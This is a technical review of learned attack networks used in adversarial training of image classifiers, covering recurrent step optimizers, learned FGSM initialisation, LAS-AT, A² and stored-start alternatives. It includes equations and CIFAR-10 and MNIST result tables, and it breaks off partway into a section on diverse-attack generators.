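The line-search experiment on MNIST motivated the recurrent network. Training with an adaptive step size had raised accuracy under PGD by 1.4 points. The line search starts with a large step along the gradient and halves it until the loss rises by at least a small fraction of what the slope predicts. When Xiong and Hsieh also used this search as an attack, accuracy fell to 86.09% for the ordinary PGD-trained classifier and 88.00% for the one trained with the line search. The lead grew from 1.4 to 1.9 points under the stronger attack, so the gain was not just resistance to a weak attack. A network might learn to pick good steps without the extra loss computation that every trial step requires.

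Write $\nabla_t$ for the gradient of the loss at the current altered image $x^t$. For each colour value of the image, the network computes

$$\delta_t = \tanh(V h_t + b_1), \qquad h_{t+1} = \tanh(U\,\nabla_t + W h_t + b_2)$$

and the image then moves by $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}(x^t+\delta_t)$, with the same projection as in PGD. The hidden state $h_t$ holds ten numbers. U has ten weights that bring in the gradient, W has a hundred that carry the old state forward, and V has ten that turn the state into a step. That makes 120 parameters, once the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ are gone. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image share these parameters, but each has its own hidden state. The network never receives the image, the label or the neighbouring pixels, so anything it uses about them has to arrive through the gradient.

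A simplified version with one hidden unit shows the effect of the memory. Suppose U = 1 and W = 0.5, and the values are small enough that tanh barely changes them. If a pixel's gradient is 0.1 three times in a row, the state goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175, and the steps grow with it. If the gradient alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the state goes from 0.1 to −0.05 to 0.075, and the steps stay small. This accumulation of past gradients is momentum, which is standard in hand-designed optimizers. PGD would move the pixel by the full step size α every time in both cases, because it uses only the gradient's sign. The recurrent network can approximate that rule too, because with a large U, tanh turns any gradient into nearly 1 or −1. Training determines where the optimizer falls between these rules, and ten hidden units allow it to combine several of them.

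The equations contain no explicit step size. A tanh output can be as large as 1, about thirty times the CIFAR-10 budget, so the network must learn a suitable scale through V. When a step is too large, the projection clips the pixel to the edge of the budget, and no gradient flows back through that pixel to φ.

### Why the biases have to go

Xiong and Hsieh removed the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ from the network because biases can push the image away from the maximum. When a search has reached the best perturbation and both the gradient and the hidden state are zero, the next step should also be zero, but a network with biases outputs $\tanh(b_1)$. If $b_1$ is 0.01, a pixel at the centre of the CIFAR-10 budget drifts to its edge in four steps. A nonzero $b_2$ causes a similar problem by making the hidden state nonzero again. Training could in principle drive both biases to zero, but Xiong and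 Hsieh thought this unlikely with only ten steps per search. Removing the biases also makes the rule symmetric. Reversing every gradient reverses every step, so the optimizer has no built-in preference for making pixels brighter or darker.

Later theory supports the argument. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Constituting Mathematical Structures for Learning to Optimize*, studied update rules for smooth convex problems. They required a rule to converge to a solution from any starting point, and to stop moving, at least in the limit, once it is there. They proved that every such rule has the form

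$$d_k = P_k \nabla f(x_k) + b_k, \qquad b_k \to 0$$

where $d_k$ is the step to subtract, $P_k$ is a bounded matrix that rescales the gradient, and $b_k$ is a bias that must fade away. A further theorem covers convex constraints, such as a perturbation budget, where the gradient at the solution may not be zero. The bias must still fade.

These theorems describe long-run behavior on convex problems, but an attack takes ten steps on a loss that is far from convex or concave. The argument also matters less for a pixel whose best value lies at the edge of the budget, because the projection holds it in place. Xiong and Hsieh do not report a run with the biases left in, so the size of the benefit from removing them is unknown.

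Removing the biases doesn't guarantee that the steps shrink to zero either. With one hidden unit and W = 2, any positive state approaches 0.96 even if the gradient stays at zero, so the pixel keeps moving. *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory* (2024) reports a related failure in a recurrent optimizer for training classifiers, whose output did not vanish over time, and the classifier's parameters diverged. In an attack, the projection would at least keep the perturbation within the budget.

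### Training the optimizer and the classifier together

The optimizer's objective is a weighted sum of the losses after each of the T = 10 steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, L\big(f_\theta(x^t),y\big), \qquad w_t = t$$

The loss after the last step counts ten times as much as the loss after the first, and the last three steps have almost half of the total weight. Counting only the final loss would match the attacker's goal exactly, but Xiong and Hsieh found that including the earlier steps worked better, because the optimizer then learned to raise the loss quickly. One training iteration goes as follows:

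1. Draw a batch of images, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and set all hidden states to zero.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the current altered images.
3. Run the recurrent network on every colour value to get a step and a new hidden state.
4. Add the steps and project the images back into the budget.
5. Compute the loss at the new images, multiply it by the step number, and add it to the optimizer's total. Return to step 2 until ten steps are complete.
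6. Change φ to raise the optimizer's total.
7. Change θ to lower the loss on the final images only.

If these instructions are followed literally, the first step does nothing, because a zero hidden state and no bias give $\delta_0 = 0$. But the optimizer's reported lead over PGD is largest in the first few steps, so the code probably computes each step from the updated state $h_{t+1}$, as recurrent networks usually do.

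Xiong and Hsieh call this version RNN-Adv. Their second version, RNN-TRADES, uses the TRADES objective, so the optimizer is trained to maximize the difference between the classifier's outputs on the clean and altered images. The noise in step 1 is essential for this version because the difference is at its minimum at the clean image. The gradient there is zero, so an optimizer without biases would never leave the starting point.

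### Results against PGD training and TRADES

All the compared methods used ten inner steps. Xiong and Hsieh attacked each classifier with ten-step and 100-step PGD, a 100-step CW attack, their own learned optimizer, and the attacker from an earlier learned defense called L2L-DA. The table gives accuracy on clean images and the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks. Each figure is the lowest of five training runs. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. VGG-16 is a plain convolutional network, and WideResNet is a wide residual network.

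| Training method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, lowest | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, lowest | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 99.17% | 94.28% | 81.11% | 40.75% | 86.28% | 45.13% |
| RNN-Adv | 99.20% | 95.51% | 81.22% | 42.89% | 85.92% | 45.98% |
| TRADES | 99.52% | 95.50% | 78.08% | 45.95% | 85.89% | 52.68% |
| RNN-TRADES | 99.46% | 95.80% | 80.76% | 47.23% | 84.21% | 54.11% |

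The learned optimizer helps in all six comparisons, mostly by one to two points. The smallest gain, 0.3 points on MNIST with TRADES, is 30 of the 10,000 test images, and it is hard to tell a gain that small from chance without knowing the spread between runs. Changing the objective mattered much more than changing the search. Moving from PGD training to TRADES while keeping the hand-designed search raised the lowest accuracy by 5.2 points on VGG-16 and 7.6 on WideResNet.

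On WideResNet, RNN-TRADES improved on TRADES mostly against attacks that maximize the same kind of loss as the optimizer. Accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 52.68% to 55.68%, but accuracy under CW rose only from 53.68% to 54.11%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The VGG-16 result is more convincing, because RNN-TRADES beat TRADES under every attack and on clean images.

Xiong and Hsieh also tried Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes drawn from ImageNet. They started with an ordinarily trained classifier, trained it adversarially for two epochs with a budget of 0.005, and attacked it with a budget five times larger. The lowest accuracy rose from 4.88% to 6.04% with RNN-Adv and from 4.80% to 5.79% with RNN-TRADES. Every method failed on about 94% of images or more, so the results are little evidence of whether the approach scales.

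### How good the learned search is

Xiong and Hsieh compared the searches by recording the loss over ten steps on four VGG-16 classifiers. The optimizer from RNN-Adv reached a higher loss than PGD and the L2L-DA attacker at every step, with the largest lead at the start. They also ran it for 40 steps, four times as many as in training. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each search.

| VGG-16 classifier | PGD, 10 steps | Learned, 10 steps | Learned, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
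|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 42.32% | 41.07% | 40.70% | 40.75% |
| TRADES | 48.83% | 48.38% | 48.27% | 48.30% |
| RNN-Adv | 44.98% | 43.21% | 42.89% | 42.89% |
| RNN-TRADES | 50.23% | 49.49% | 49.28% | 49.42% |

Ten learned steps achieved roughly 80% to 90% of what PGD gained by going from 10 steps to 100. Three of these four classifiers had trained without this optimizer, so the rule, unlike Baluja and Fischer's attackers, is not tied to one set of weights. The gradient supplies everything specific to the classifier, which would explain this. The 30 extra steps lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points, which suggests that the search had nearly finished after ten.

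The same table shows why the gains in robustness are small. Ten-step PGD was already within about two points of 100-step PGD on every classifier, so a better search of the same kind could find few additional mistakes. A different kind of attack could find more. On the TRADES classifier, CW reduced accuracy to 45.94%, while the learned optimizer reduced it only to 48.27% after 40 steps. The optimizer learns to raise the training loss, so it doesn't help find perturbations that cause mistakes at a lower loss.

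To check for gradient masking, Xiong and Hsieh tested the defended classifiers on adversarial examples made on separate VGG-16 networks. On examples from a PGD-trained network, accuracy was 63.17% for RNN-Adv and 62.57% for PGD training, and 67.09% for RNN-TRADES and 65.41% for TRADES. These black-box attacks lowered accuracy much less than the white-box ones, as they should if the gradients are informative. The results are poor evidence of extra robustness, though, because RNN-TRADES also led TRADES by 2.7 points on clean images. Examples from an undefended network barely worked on any of the classifiers.

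The researchers also plotted the loss around an image along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random direction. The highest loss on the plot fell from about 7.61 with PGD training to 3.66 with RNN-Adv, which they take as further evidence of robustness. But accuracy rose by only about two points, so much of the drop probably comes from the model making mistakes with lower confidence.

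### Why ten steps work and longer searches are harder

Two known problems account for much of learned optimizers' poor record on long tasks. One is short-horizon bias. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that tuning an optimizer on short runs favours step sizes that are too small for long runs. On a noisy problem, shrinking the step size lowers the loss immediately because it damps the fluctuations in steep directions, but it also stalls the already slow progress in shallow directions. With a horizon of 100 steps, the resulting learning rates were too small by several orders of magnitude.

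An attack inside adversarial training largely avoids this bias. The optimizer trains on ten steps and has to perform well over the same number, and Wu and colleagues note that the bias is not a problem when the task itself is short. An attack on a fixed image and classifier also has little or no noise in its gradients, and their analysis of a simple quadratic problem without noise found that choosing each step greedily was optimal.

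Exploding gradients are the other problem. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked out the simplest case, in which the only thing to learn is the step size η of gradient descent. The derivative of the final loss with respect to η contains the product

$$\prod_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta H_j\big)$$

where $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step j. If each factor stretches some direction by 1.5, the product reaches about 38 after ten steps and about $3\times10^{17}$ after a hundred. The gradient for the optimizer's parameters then becomes useless. Cutting the chain into short pieces keeps the numbers manageable but biases the gradient. In one test, Metz and colleagues started near the best learning rate, and training on short pieces moved it away and made the results worse.

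Xiong and Hsieh report no exploding gradients at T = 10. They suggest that a learned optimizer could eventually update the classifier too, which would make adversarial training fully automatic but would require learning over many thousands of steps. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, still describe long runs as a weakness of learned optimizers and hand-designed optimizers as the dominant choice. Their method restarts practice runs from late, difficult points and has the network imitate a hand-designed optimizer at first. It beat AdamW, a standard optimizer, on every task they tested, and beat the newer Muon on two small language models but not on a larger one. These were ordinary training tasks. Adversarially training a classifier would be harder because the training examples change with the classifier's weights.

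A more basic limitation is that the learned optimizer still needs a classifier gradient at every step. Learning the update rule adds computation on top of those gradients, and RNN-Adv took about twice as long to train as the PGD version. Since the learned optimizer's advantage is largest in the first few steps, it might match ten-step PGD in three or four. Xiong and Hsieh trained only with ten steps, so they did not test whether using fewer would save time.

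### Later work

No new recurrent attacker trained together with a classifier seems to have appeared between 2023 and 2026. *M-L2O* (2023), a paper on adapting learned optimizers to new tasks, names only the methods of Jiang and colleagues and of Xiong and Hsieh as examples from adversarial training. Researchers have instead applied the idea to related problems. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a recurrent attack optimizer for testing finished defenses. *GENADA* (2026) applies a learned network repeatedly to perturb time series, but against a frozen classifier. Its training backpropagates through only the last few steps, two out of six in one example. *L2O-CCG* (2026) uses an unrolled learned optimizer to search for the worst-case scenario that a plan must withstand, and involves no classifier.

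The step-size problem that motivated Xiong and Hsieh persists. According to *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a single fixed step size makes training brittle, because small steps waste iterations and large ones can make the search diverge. The paper uses a hand-designed rule that estimates the curvature from recent steps to choose a step size, then backtracks if the loss doesn't rise enough. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, as its inner search. Both methods adapt the step size without training a second network. Xiong and Hsieh's main comparison includes no classifier trained with an adaptive-step version of PGD, so it remains unclear whether their gain of one or two points came from learning the rule or simply from varying the step size.

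## Networks that choose the starting point or settings of a gradient attack

Xiong and Hsieh's recurrent network decides every step of the attack. Other learned attackers choose only the starting point or settings and leave the steps to FGSM or PGD. In FGSM-SDI, a network chooses the starting point for a single FGSM step. In LAS-AT, it chooses PGD's budget, step size and number of steps for each image. In A², it builds the attack from a set of operations and step sizes. One advantage of this approach is that the gradient steps might still produce a usable attack when the network chooses poorly.

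### A learned start for one FGSM step

FGSM training often starts each attack from a random point within the budget, which delays catastrophic overfitting, a sudden fall of robust accuracy towards zero. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, replaced the random point with the output of a small generator network. The generator receives the image and the sign of the classifier's gradient at that image, stacked as six channels, much like L2L's gradient attacker. It has two convolutional layers with a residual block between them, and it outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each colour value. The attack is then

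$$s = \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big), \qquad \eta = \epsilon\, g_\phi(x,s)$$

$$\delta = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big)$$

The classifier computes two gradients per image, one for the generator to read and one for the FGSM step. Both networks train on the loss at the final perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta(\phi)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

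The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so no gradient reaches φ through the FGSM step. Gradients reach φ only through the starting value η, and only at pixels that the projection leaves unclipped. According to a later review, *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the step size α equals ε. With a step that large, a pixel avoids clipping only if its starting value and its step have opposite signs, so the generator learns only from those pixels.

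Jia and colleagues update the generator once every 20 classifier steps. Robust accuracy rose as they lengthened this interval from 1 to 20, and fell slightly at longer intervals. Wang and Yu's earlier attacker, which did not take a gradient as input, needed five steps per classifier step.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a small residual network, after 110 epochs. The second column shows how many gradients each attack computes per image during training.

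| Training attack | Gradients | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 83.82% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-SDI, generator reads image only | 1 | 89.64% | 13.72% | 4.04% |
| FGSM-SDI, generator reads gradient only | 2 | 86.08% | 48.44% | 48.49% |
| FGSM-SDI, generator reads both | 2 | 85.25% | 52.05% | 50.29% |
| PGD, two steps | 2 | 86.64% | 47.05% | 47.31% |
| PGD, four steps | 4 | 86.61% | 47.27% | 47.82% |
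| PGD, ten steps | 10 | 82.65% | 52.52% | 51.28% |

Training with FGSM-SDI gives robust accuracy within one percentage point of ten-step PGD training, and higher clean accuracy. On WideResNet-34-10, it reached 54.95% accuracy under PGD-20 and 53.68% under CW, compared with 55.07% and 53.84% for PGD training.

The lead over a random start is so large only because the random-start classifier had collapsed by the last epoch. At its best epoch, it scored 41.55% under PGD-20. With a shorter schedule of 30 epochs, it didn't collapse and reached 46.47% under PGD-20 and 46.21% under CW, while FGSM-SDI reached 50.65% and 48.57%. This lead of two to four points is a better estimate of the combined effect of the generator and the extra gradient.

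Two-step PGD is the closest comparison to FGSM-SDI because it uses the same number of gradients. FGSM-SDI beats it by five points under PGD-20 and three under CW, which Jia and colleagues attribute to more varied perturbations. But their two-step PGD used steps of half the budget, so a pixel whose two gradients have opposite signs ends up back where it started, while FGSM-SDI's last step is the full budget. Jia and colleagues report no two-step attack with a last step that large, so some of the lead may come from the step size.

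In the comparison of generator inputs, the image-only generator did far worse than the other two, which fits the earlier evidence that an attacker needs the gradient. But its attack also used one gradient instead of two, and two-step PGD avoided collapse without any generator, so the number of gradients may explain some of the difference.

### Choosing PGD's settings for each image

The usual PGD settings for CIFAR-10 are a budget of 8/255, ten steps and a step size of 2/255 for every image throughout training. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a strategy network to choose these settings for each image. The network is a ResNet-18 that receives only the image and outputs probabilities for budgets from 3/255 to 15/255, step sizes from 1/255 to 6/255, and 3 to 15 steps. Training samples one combination from these probabilities and runs ordinary PGD with it, so the attack still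 computes every gradient step.

Like the image-only attackers described earlier, the strategy network receives no information about the current classifier. This matters less here because PGD recomputes the classifier's gradients at every step, so the attack direction stays current even if an outdated strategy network chooses poor settings.

The usual way to train an attacker, backpropagating from the loss through the perturbation to φ, doesn't work for these choices. The number of steps is a whole number, and there is no attack with 7.01 steps whose loss would show which way to adjust it. LAS-AT instead uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning, which needs only the score of each sampled choice. If a is the sampled combination of settings, p(a|x) its probability and S(a) its score, then

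$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_a\big[S(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_a\big[S(a)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(a\mid x)\big]$$

Each update makes the sampled settings more probable in proportion to their score. Suppose there are two options, A and B, each with probability one half, and their scores are 3 and 1. Sampling A raises the network's raw output for A by 1.5 (times the learning rate), and sampling B lowers it by 0.5. The average change is +0.5, which equals the true derivative, but no single sample gives that value. Training relies on this noisy estimate because it can't backpropagate from the score to the network.

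The score has three terms. Write $x_a$ for the image after PGD with settings a, and θ′ for the classifier's parameters after one trial gradient step on $x_a$. Then

$$S(a) = \underbrace{L\big(f_\theta(x_a),y\big)}_{\text{current attack}} \;-\; 2\,\underbrace{L\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),y\big)}_{\text{robustness after update}} \;-\; 4\,\underbrace{L\big(f_{\theta'}(x),y\big)}_{\text{clean loss after update}}$$

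The current-attack term is the classifier's loss on the altered image, which is the usual objective for a learned attacker. The robustness term is the updated classifier's loss on x′, which comes from a new attack on the same image using the standard ten-step PGD settings against that classifier. A low loss on x′ means that one step of training on $x_a$ left the classifier robust to the standard attack. The clean-loss term similarly measures the updated classifier's loss on the unaltered image.

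The current-attack term alone would tend to favour the largest budgets, since a larger allowed change can make the attack stronger. The other two terms reward settings that make good training examples, so the strategy network is trained partly to help the classifier. The classifier still minimizes only its loss on $x_a$, so the two networks no longer optimize a single loss in opposite directions.

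The two additional terms had a small effect. On ResNet-18, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 53.15% with fixed settings, 53.88% with the current-attack term alone and 54.29% with all three terms. The two terms therefore added 0.41 points, less than the 0.76-point range (53.53% to 54.29%) that Jia and colleagues found by varying only how often the strategy network updates. They chose an interval of 40. Judging by the training times, this means one strategy update for every 40 classifier updates, although the paper's text gives the reverse ratio.

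The CIFAR-10 results below are for WideResNet-34-10. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a training method that perturbs the classifier's weights as well as the images.

| Training method | PGD settings | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | fixed | 85.17% | 55.08% | 53.91% |
| PGD adversarial training | LAS-AT | 86.23% | 56.49% | 55.73% |
| TRADES | fixed | 85.72% | 56.10% | 53.87% |
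| TRADES | LAS-AT | 85.24% | 57.07% | 55.45% |
| AWP | fixed | 85.57% | 58.13% | 56.03% |
| AWP | LAS-AT | 87.74% | 60.16% | 58.22% |

LAS-AT's gains are one to two points, and in all three pairs they are slightly larger under CW than under PGD-20. Xiong and Hsieh's learned optimizer, by contrast, lost most of its gain under CW when used with TRADES on the same kind of wide network. LAS-AT's improvement is therefore less likely to be specific to one loss.

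Whether choosing settings for each image helps is less clear. The strategy network used the whole range of budgets early in training, but a few large ones dominated by the end. Fixed-setting training never exceeds 8/255, so LAS-AT may benefit just from training on larger perturbations in the later stages. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, LAS-AT was more robust under every attack than random search and two automatic tuning methods over the same ranges. However, they don't report a comparison with a schedule that raises the budget in the same way for all images, which would have tested whether the gains come from the larger budgets or from choosing settings for each image.

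### Building an attack from a menu

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A²*, gave the network control over each step separately. Their attacker is a chain of ten cells, and each cell makes one move. A cell picks one of seven operations:

- a step along the gradient or along its sign
- either of these with momentum
- Gaussian or uniform random noise
- no move at all

It also sets a step size by taking a weighted average of five values, from η down to η/10,000, where η is a fixed maximum (2/255 in the basic version). PGD is the special case in which every cell picks the sign step at full size. Ten cells allow 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) sequences of operations, too many to try one by one.

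The network bases its choice on the gradient at the current altered image. It multiplies the gradient by a learned matrix to get a short vector, the query. Each operation has its own learned vector, the key, and its score $e_o$ is the dot product of the query and the key. This is the attention mechanism used in language models. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the operations, and a separate set of scores gives the weights for the step sizes.

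The step size is easy to train because a weighted average changes smoothly with its weights. The operation is a discrete choice, so A² needs a way around the problem that led LAS-AT to REINFORCE. It uses the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\gamma_o = \frac{\exp\big((e_o+\kappa_o)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{o'}\exp\big((e_{o'}+\kappa_{o'})/\tau\big)}$$

Each $\kappa_o$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Picking the operation with the highest noisy score is the same as sampling from the original probabilities. A softmax with a low temperature τ approximates this pick by giving that operation a weight close to 1 and the others weights close to 0. Since the noise doesn't depend on φ, the weights vary smoothly with the scores, and backpropagation can pass the gradient of the classifier's loss through them to the network. The method works here because A² always runs ten cells, and "no move" replaces stopping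 early. After each classifier update, the attacker takes one gradient step to raise the loss.

Against trained classifiers, A² is a slightly stronger attack than PGD with the same number of steps. On a wide network trained with TRADES and AWP, accuracy was 60.22% under ten-step PGD, 59.67% under ten-step A², and 59.49% under 100-step PGD. As with the recurrent optimizer, ten learned steps gave most of the benefit of increasing PGD from ten steps to 100.

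Training results on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10 are as follows.

| Training method | Inner attack | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | PGD | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| PGD adversarial training | A² | 84.54% | 54.68% | 51.17% |
| TRADES | PGD | 84.65% | 56.33% | 54.20% |
| TRADES | A² | 85.54% | 59.84% | 56.61% |
| AWP | PGD | 85.57% | 58.14% | 55.96% |
| AWP | A² | 87.54% | 59.50% | 57.42% |

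The top baseline probably combines figures from different classifiers. Its clean accuracy, and the FGSM accuracy of 56.10% that Xu and colleagues give for it, match Mądry and colleagues' original classifier, but that classifier scored 45.8% under PGD-20, not the baseline's 52.68%. A more careful comparison used a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, and ran each method five times. The best PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 52.79% to 52.96% with ordinary adversarial training, and from 55.39% to 55.71% with AWP. These small gains are more consistent with the attack results than the wide network's gains of 1.4 to 3.5 points. On SVHN, the gain was larger, from 53.36% to 56.76%.

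### What remains when the network is poor

Keeping a gradient step may guarantee the attack some minimum strength, depending on how much of the step's effect the network can undo.

In FGSM-SDI, the generator's starting point can cancel the attack entirely. With a step the size of the budget, each pixel ends somewhere between its original value and the edge of the budget, on the side that the second gradient indicates. For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1), a budget of 0.1 and an input labelled +1, this means that the attack never increases the margin, but how much it cuts the margin depends on the start. A generator that outputs zero leaves plain FGSM, which finds the worst perturbation, (−0.1, +0.1), and cuts the margin by the full 0.3. A uniformly random start cuts it by 0.225 on average. If the generator proposes (+0.1, −0.1), the FGSM step brings both values back to zero, and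 the classifier trains on a clean image.

In the linear case, a larger step would guarantee a minimum attack strength. The standard random-start method uses a step of 1.25ε, so even from the worst start, every pixel ends up a quarter of the budget in the harmful direction. That method still collapsed after about 70 epochs in the experiments by Jia and colleagues. The loss surface of a deep classifier can curve so that a single gradient points the wrong way, in which case even a large step gives a weak attack. The image-only version of FGSM-SDI, which also relies on one gradient, failed in the same way despite its FGSM step.

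A² doesn't guarantee a minimum attack strength either, because every cell can choose noise or no move. When Xu and colleagues trained the attacker against a fixed classifier, its early random combinations were much less effective, and it took 10 to 20 epochs to become strong and stable. A rough calculation helps explain the weak start: four of the seven operations follow the gradient, and if an untrained attacker gives every option equal weight, the average step size is about 0.22η. With η at 2/255, ten cells then move a pixel about 2.5/255 along the gradient, less than a third of the budget. In joint training, the classifier would face these weak attacks for its first epochs. That may do little harm, because the classifier is also weak then, but nothing in the design prevents the attacker from returning to weak attacks later.

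LAS-AT's attacks have a minimum strength because the strategy network can choose only settings that produce a working attack. The weakest attack it can choose takes three PGD steps of 1/255, which moves a pixel at most 3/255 and is poor preparation for a test at 8/255. But this attack recomputes its gradient at every step, so it is less vulnerable to misleading gradients than FGSM. The developer sets the limits on the settings and could make the weakest attack stronger by raising the smallest budget and step count. Because LAS-AT still computes a gradient at every step, it saves none of PGD's gradient computations.

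### Stored and random starts as rivals

Xiaojun Jia, the first author of FGSM-SDI and LAS-AT, also led the work that most directly challenges the need to learn a start. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, started FGSM from perturbations left over from earlier in training. This needs memory to store them but no generator, and only one gradient per image. The simplest version reuses the perturbations from the previous batch, although they belong to different images. Another keeps each image's own perturbation until the next epoch. The strongest version accumulates each image's signed gradients over all epochs:

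$$m_{t+1} = 0.3\,m_t + s_t, \qquad \delta_t = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\eta_t + \alpha s_t\big), \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\eta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the sign of the gradient at the start $\eta_t$ in epoch t, $\delta_t$ is the perturbation used for training, and $\eta_{t+1}$ is the start for the next epoch. They also added a regularizer to the classifier's loss:

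$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),y\big) + 10\,\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta_t)-f_\theta(x+\eta_t)\big\|_2^2$$

The second term penalizes any change in the classifier's output between the start and end of the FGSM step. This makes the loss smoother over the region the step crosses, so the gradient at the start is a better guide for the step. The table shows the effect of each idea separately on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, at the last epoch. The figures for FGSM-SDI come from experiments in its own paper with the same network and schedule.

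| Start of the FGSM step | PGD-50, no regularizer | CW, no regularizer | PGD-50, regularizer | CW, regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02% | 0.00% | 50.63% | 48.76% |
| Previous batch | 44.39% | 43.82% | 53.33% | 50.12% |
| Same image, previous epoch | 44.97% | 43.80% | 53.63% | 50.12% |
| Same image, all epochs | 45.69% | 44.80% | 54.17% | 50.75% |
| FGSM-SDI generator | 51.79% | 50.29% | not given | not given |

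Without the regularizer, the generator beats the best stored start by about six points. With the regularizer, the simpler stored start beats the generator by about two points under PGD-50 and half a point under CW. Most of the improvement comes from the regularizer, a separate change to the training that prevents collapse even with a random start.

The previous-batch result weakens the case that each image needs its own starting point, because perturbations made for other images worked almost as well as those made for the same image. FGSM-SDI's lead in the unregularized columns may also come partly from its additional gradient, since the methods with stored starting points use only one.

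In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that training a generator greatly reduces efficiency, and they develop the simple starting points further instead. They give more weight to stored gradients that fooled the classifier and average the classifier's parameters over training. On WideResNet-34-10, their method reached 59.79% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 54.60% for FGSM-SDI.

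The 2023 review also did without stored perturbations. Jia and colleagues compared six starting points without regularizers and found the learned one the most robust, but they chose a random one because it takes less computation. The random start shifts each colour value up or down by half the perturbation budget. Adding a regularizer that limits how fast the classifier's outputs and internal features change between the start and end of the attack raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 44.23% to 54.29% under PGD-50, and from 45.89% to 50.41% under CW. With weight averaging and Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, accuracy reached 56.36% and 51.40%.

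The simple starts reach this robustness with lower clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, the review's full method scored 81.34% on clean images and the best stored start scored 81.72%, compared with 85.25% for FGSM-SDI. Under CW, both beat FGSM-SDI by about a point or less. None of these papers reports training a generator together with one of the regularizers, so they show that this level of robustness does not require a learned start, but not whether one would improve the stronger methods.

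## Attackers that learn many perturbations for each image

LAS-AT samples its settings and A² samples its operations, so both can attack the same image differently each time, but neither training objective rewards variety. A few other learned attackers are trained with objectives that favour different perturbations of the same image. These attackers either take random noise as input or produce a distribution to sample from.

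### Why one perturbation may be too few

Suppose a classifier has two weak points near an image, perturbation A with a loss of 3.0 and perturbation B with a loss of 2.9. A deterministic attacker outputs A, and the classifier trains until the loss at A is 0.5. If that training doesn't change the loss at B, the training loss has fallen by 2.5 but the worst-case loss has fallen by only 0.1, and the amortization gap has grown from 0 to 2.4. The attacker may then switch to B, and the classifier may lose its resistance to A while it learns to resist B. An attacker can instead use what game theorists call a mixed strategy, outputting each perturbation half the time, so that the classifier has to learn to resist both at once.

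Real cases are less extreme, because training on one perturbation usually helps against similar ones, and PGD's random starts already provide some variety. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, measured this variety against an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier. PGD perturbations of the same image from different starts were 1.56 apart on average (in Euclidean distance), while samples from a learned distribution were 1.95 apart. If every colour value were changed by the full budget, these distances would mean that two perturbations had opposite signs on about 20% of the values for PGD and 31% for the learned distribution, compared with 50% for two random sign patterns.

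### L2L-DA

Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, built on L2L, whose gradient attacker gives one fixed output for each image and classifier. Their method, L2L-DA, adds a vector of random noise z to the image and gradient that the generator receives, and applies the generator repeatedly. In outline, one pass is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\, g_\phi\big(x^{t},\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y),\,z\big)\Big)$$

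The settings in Jang and colleagues' published code suggest that they used ten passes, a step setting α of 0.25 and eight random numbers in z. If α is a fraction of the budget, the largest step is the same fraction of the budget as in Mądry and colleagues' PGD training.

The classification loss alone gives the generator no reason to use z, so L2L-DA adds a diversity loss. The code names its weight after diversity-sensitive GANs, which reward a generator when different noise produces different outputs. The generator's objective is therefore probably close to

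$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_z),y\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\|\delta_z-\delta_{z'}\|}{\|z-z'\|}\Big]$$

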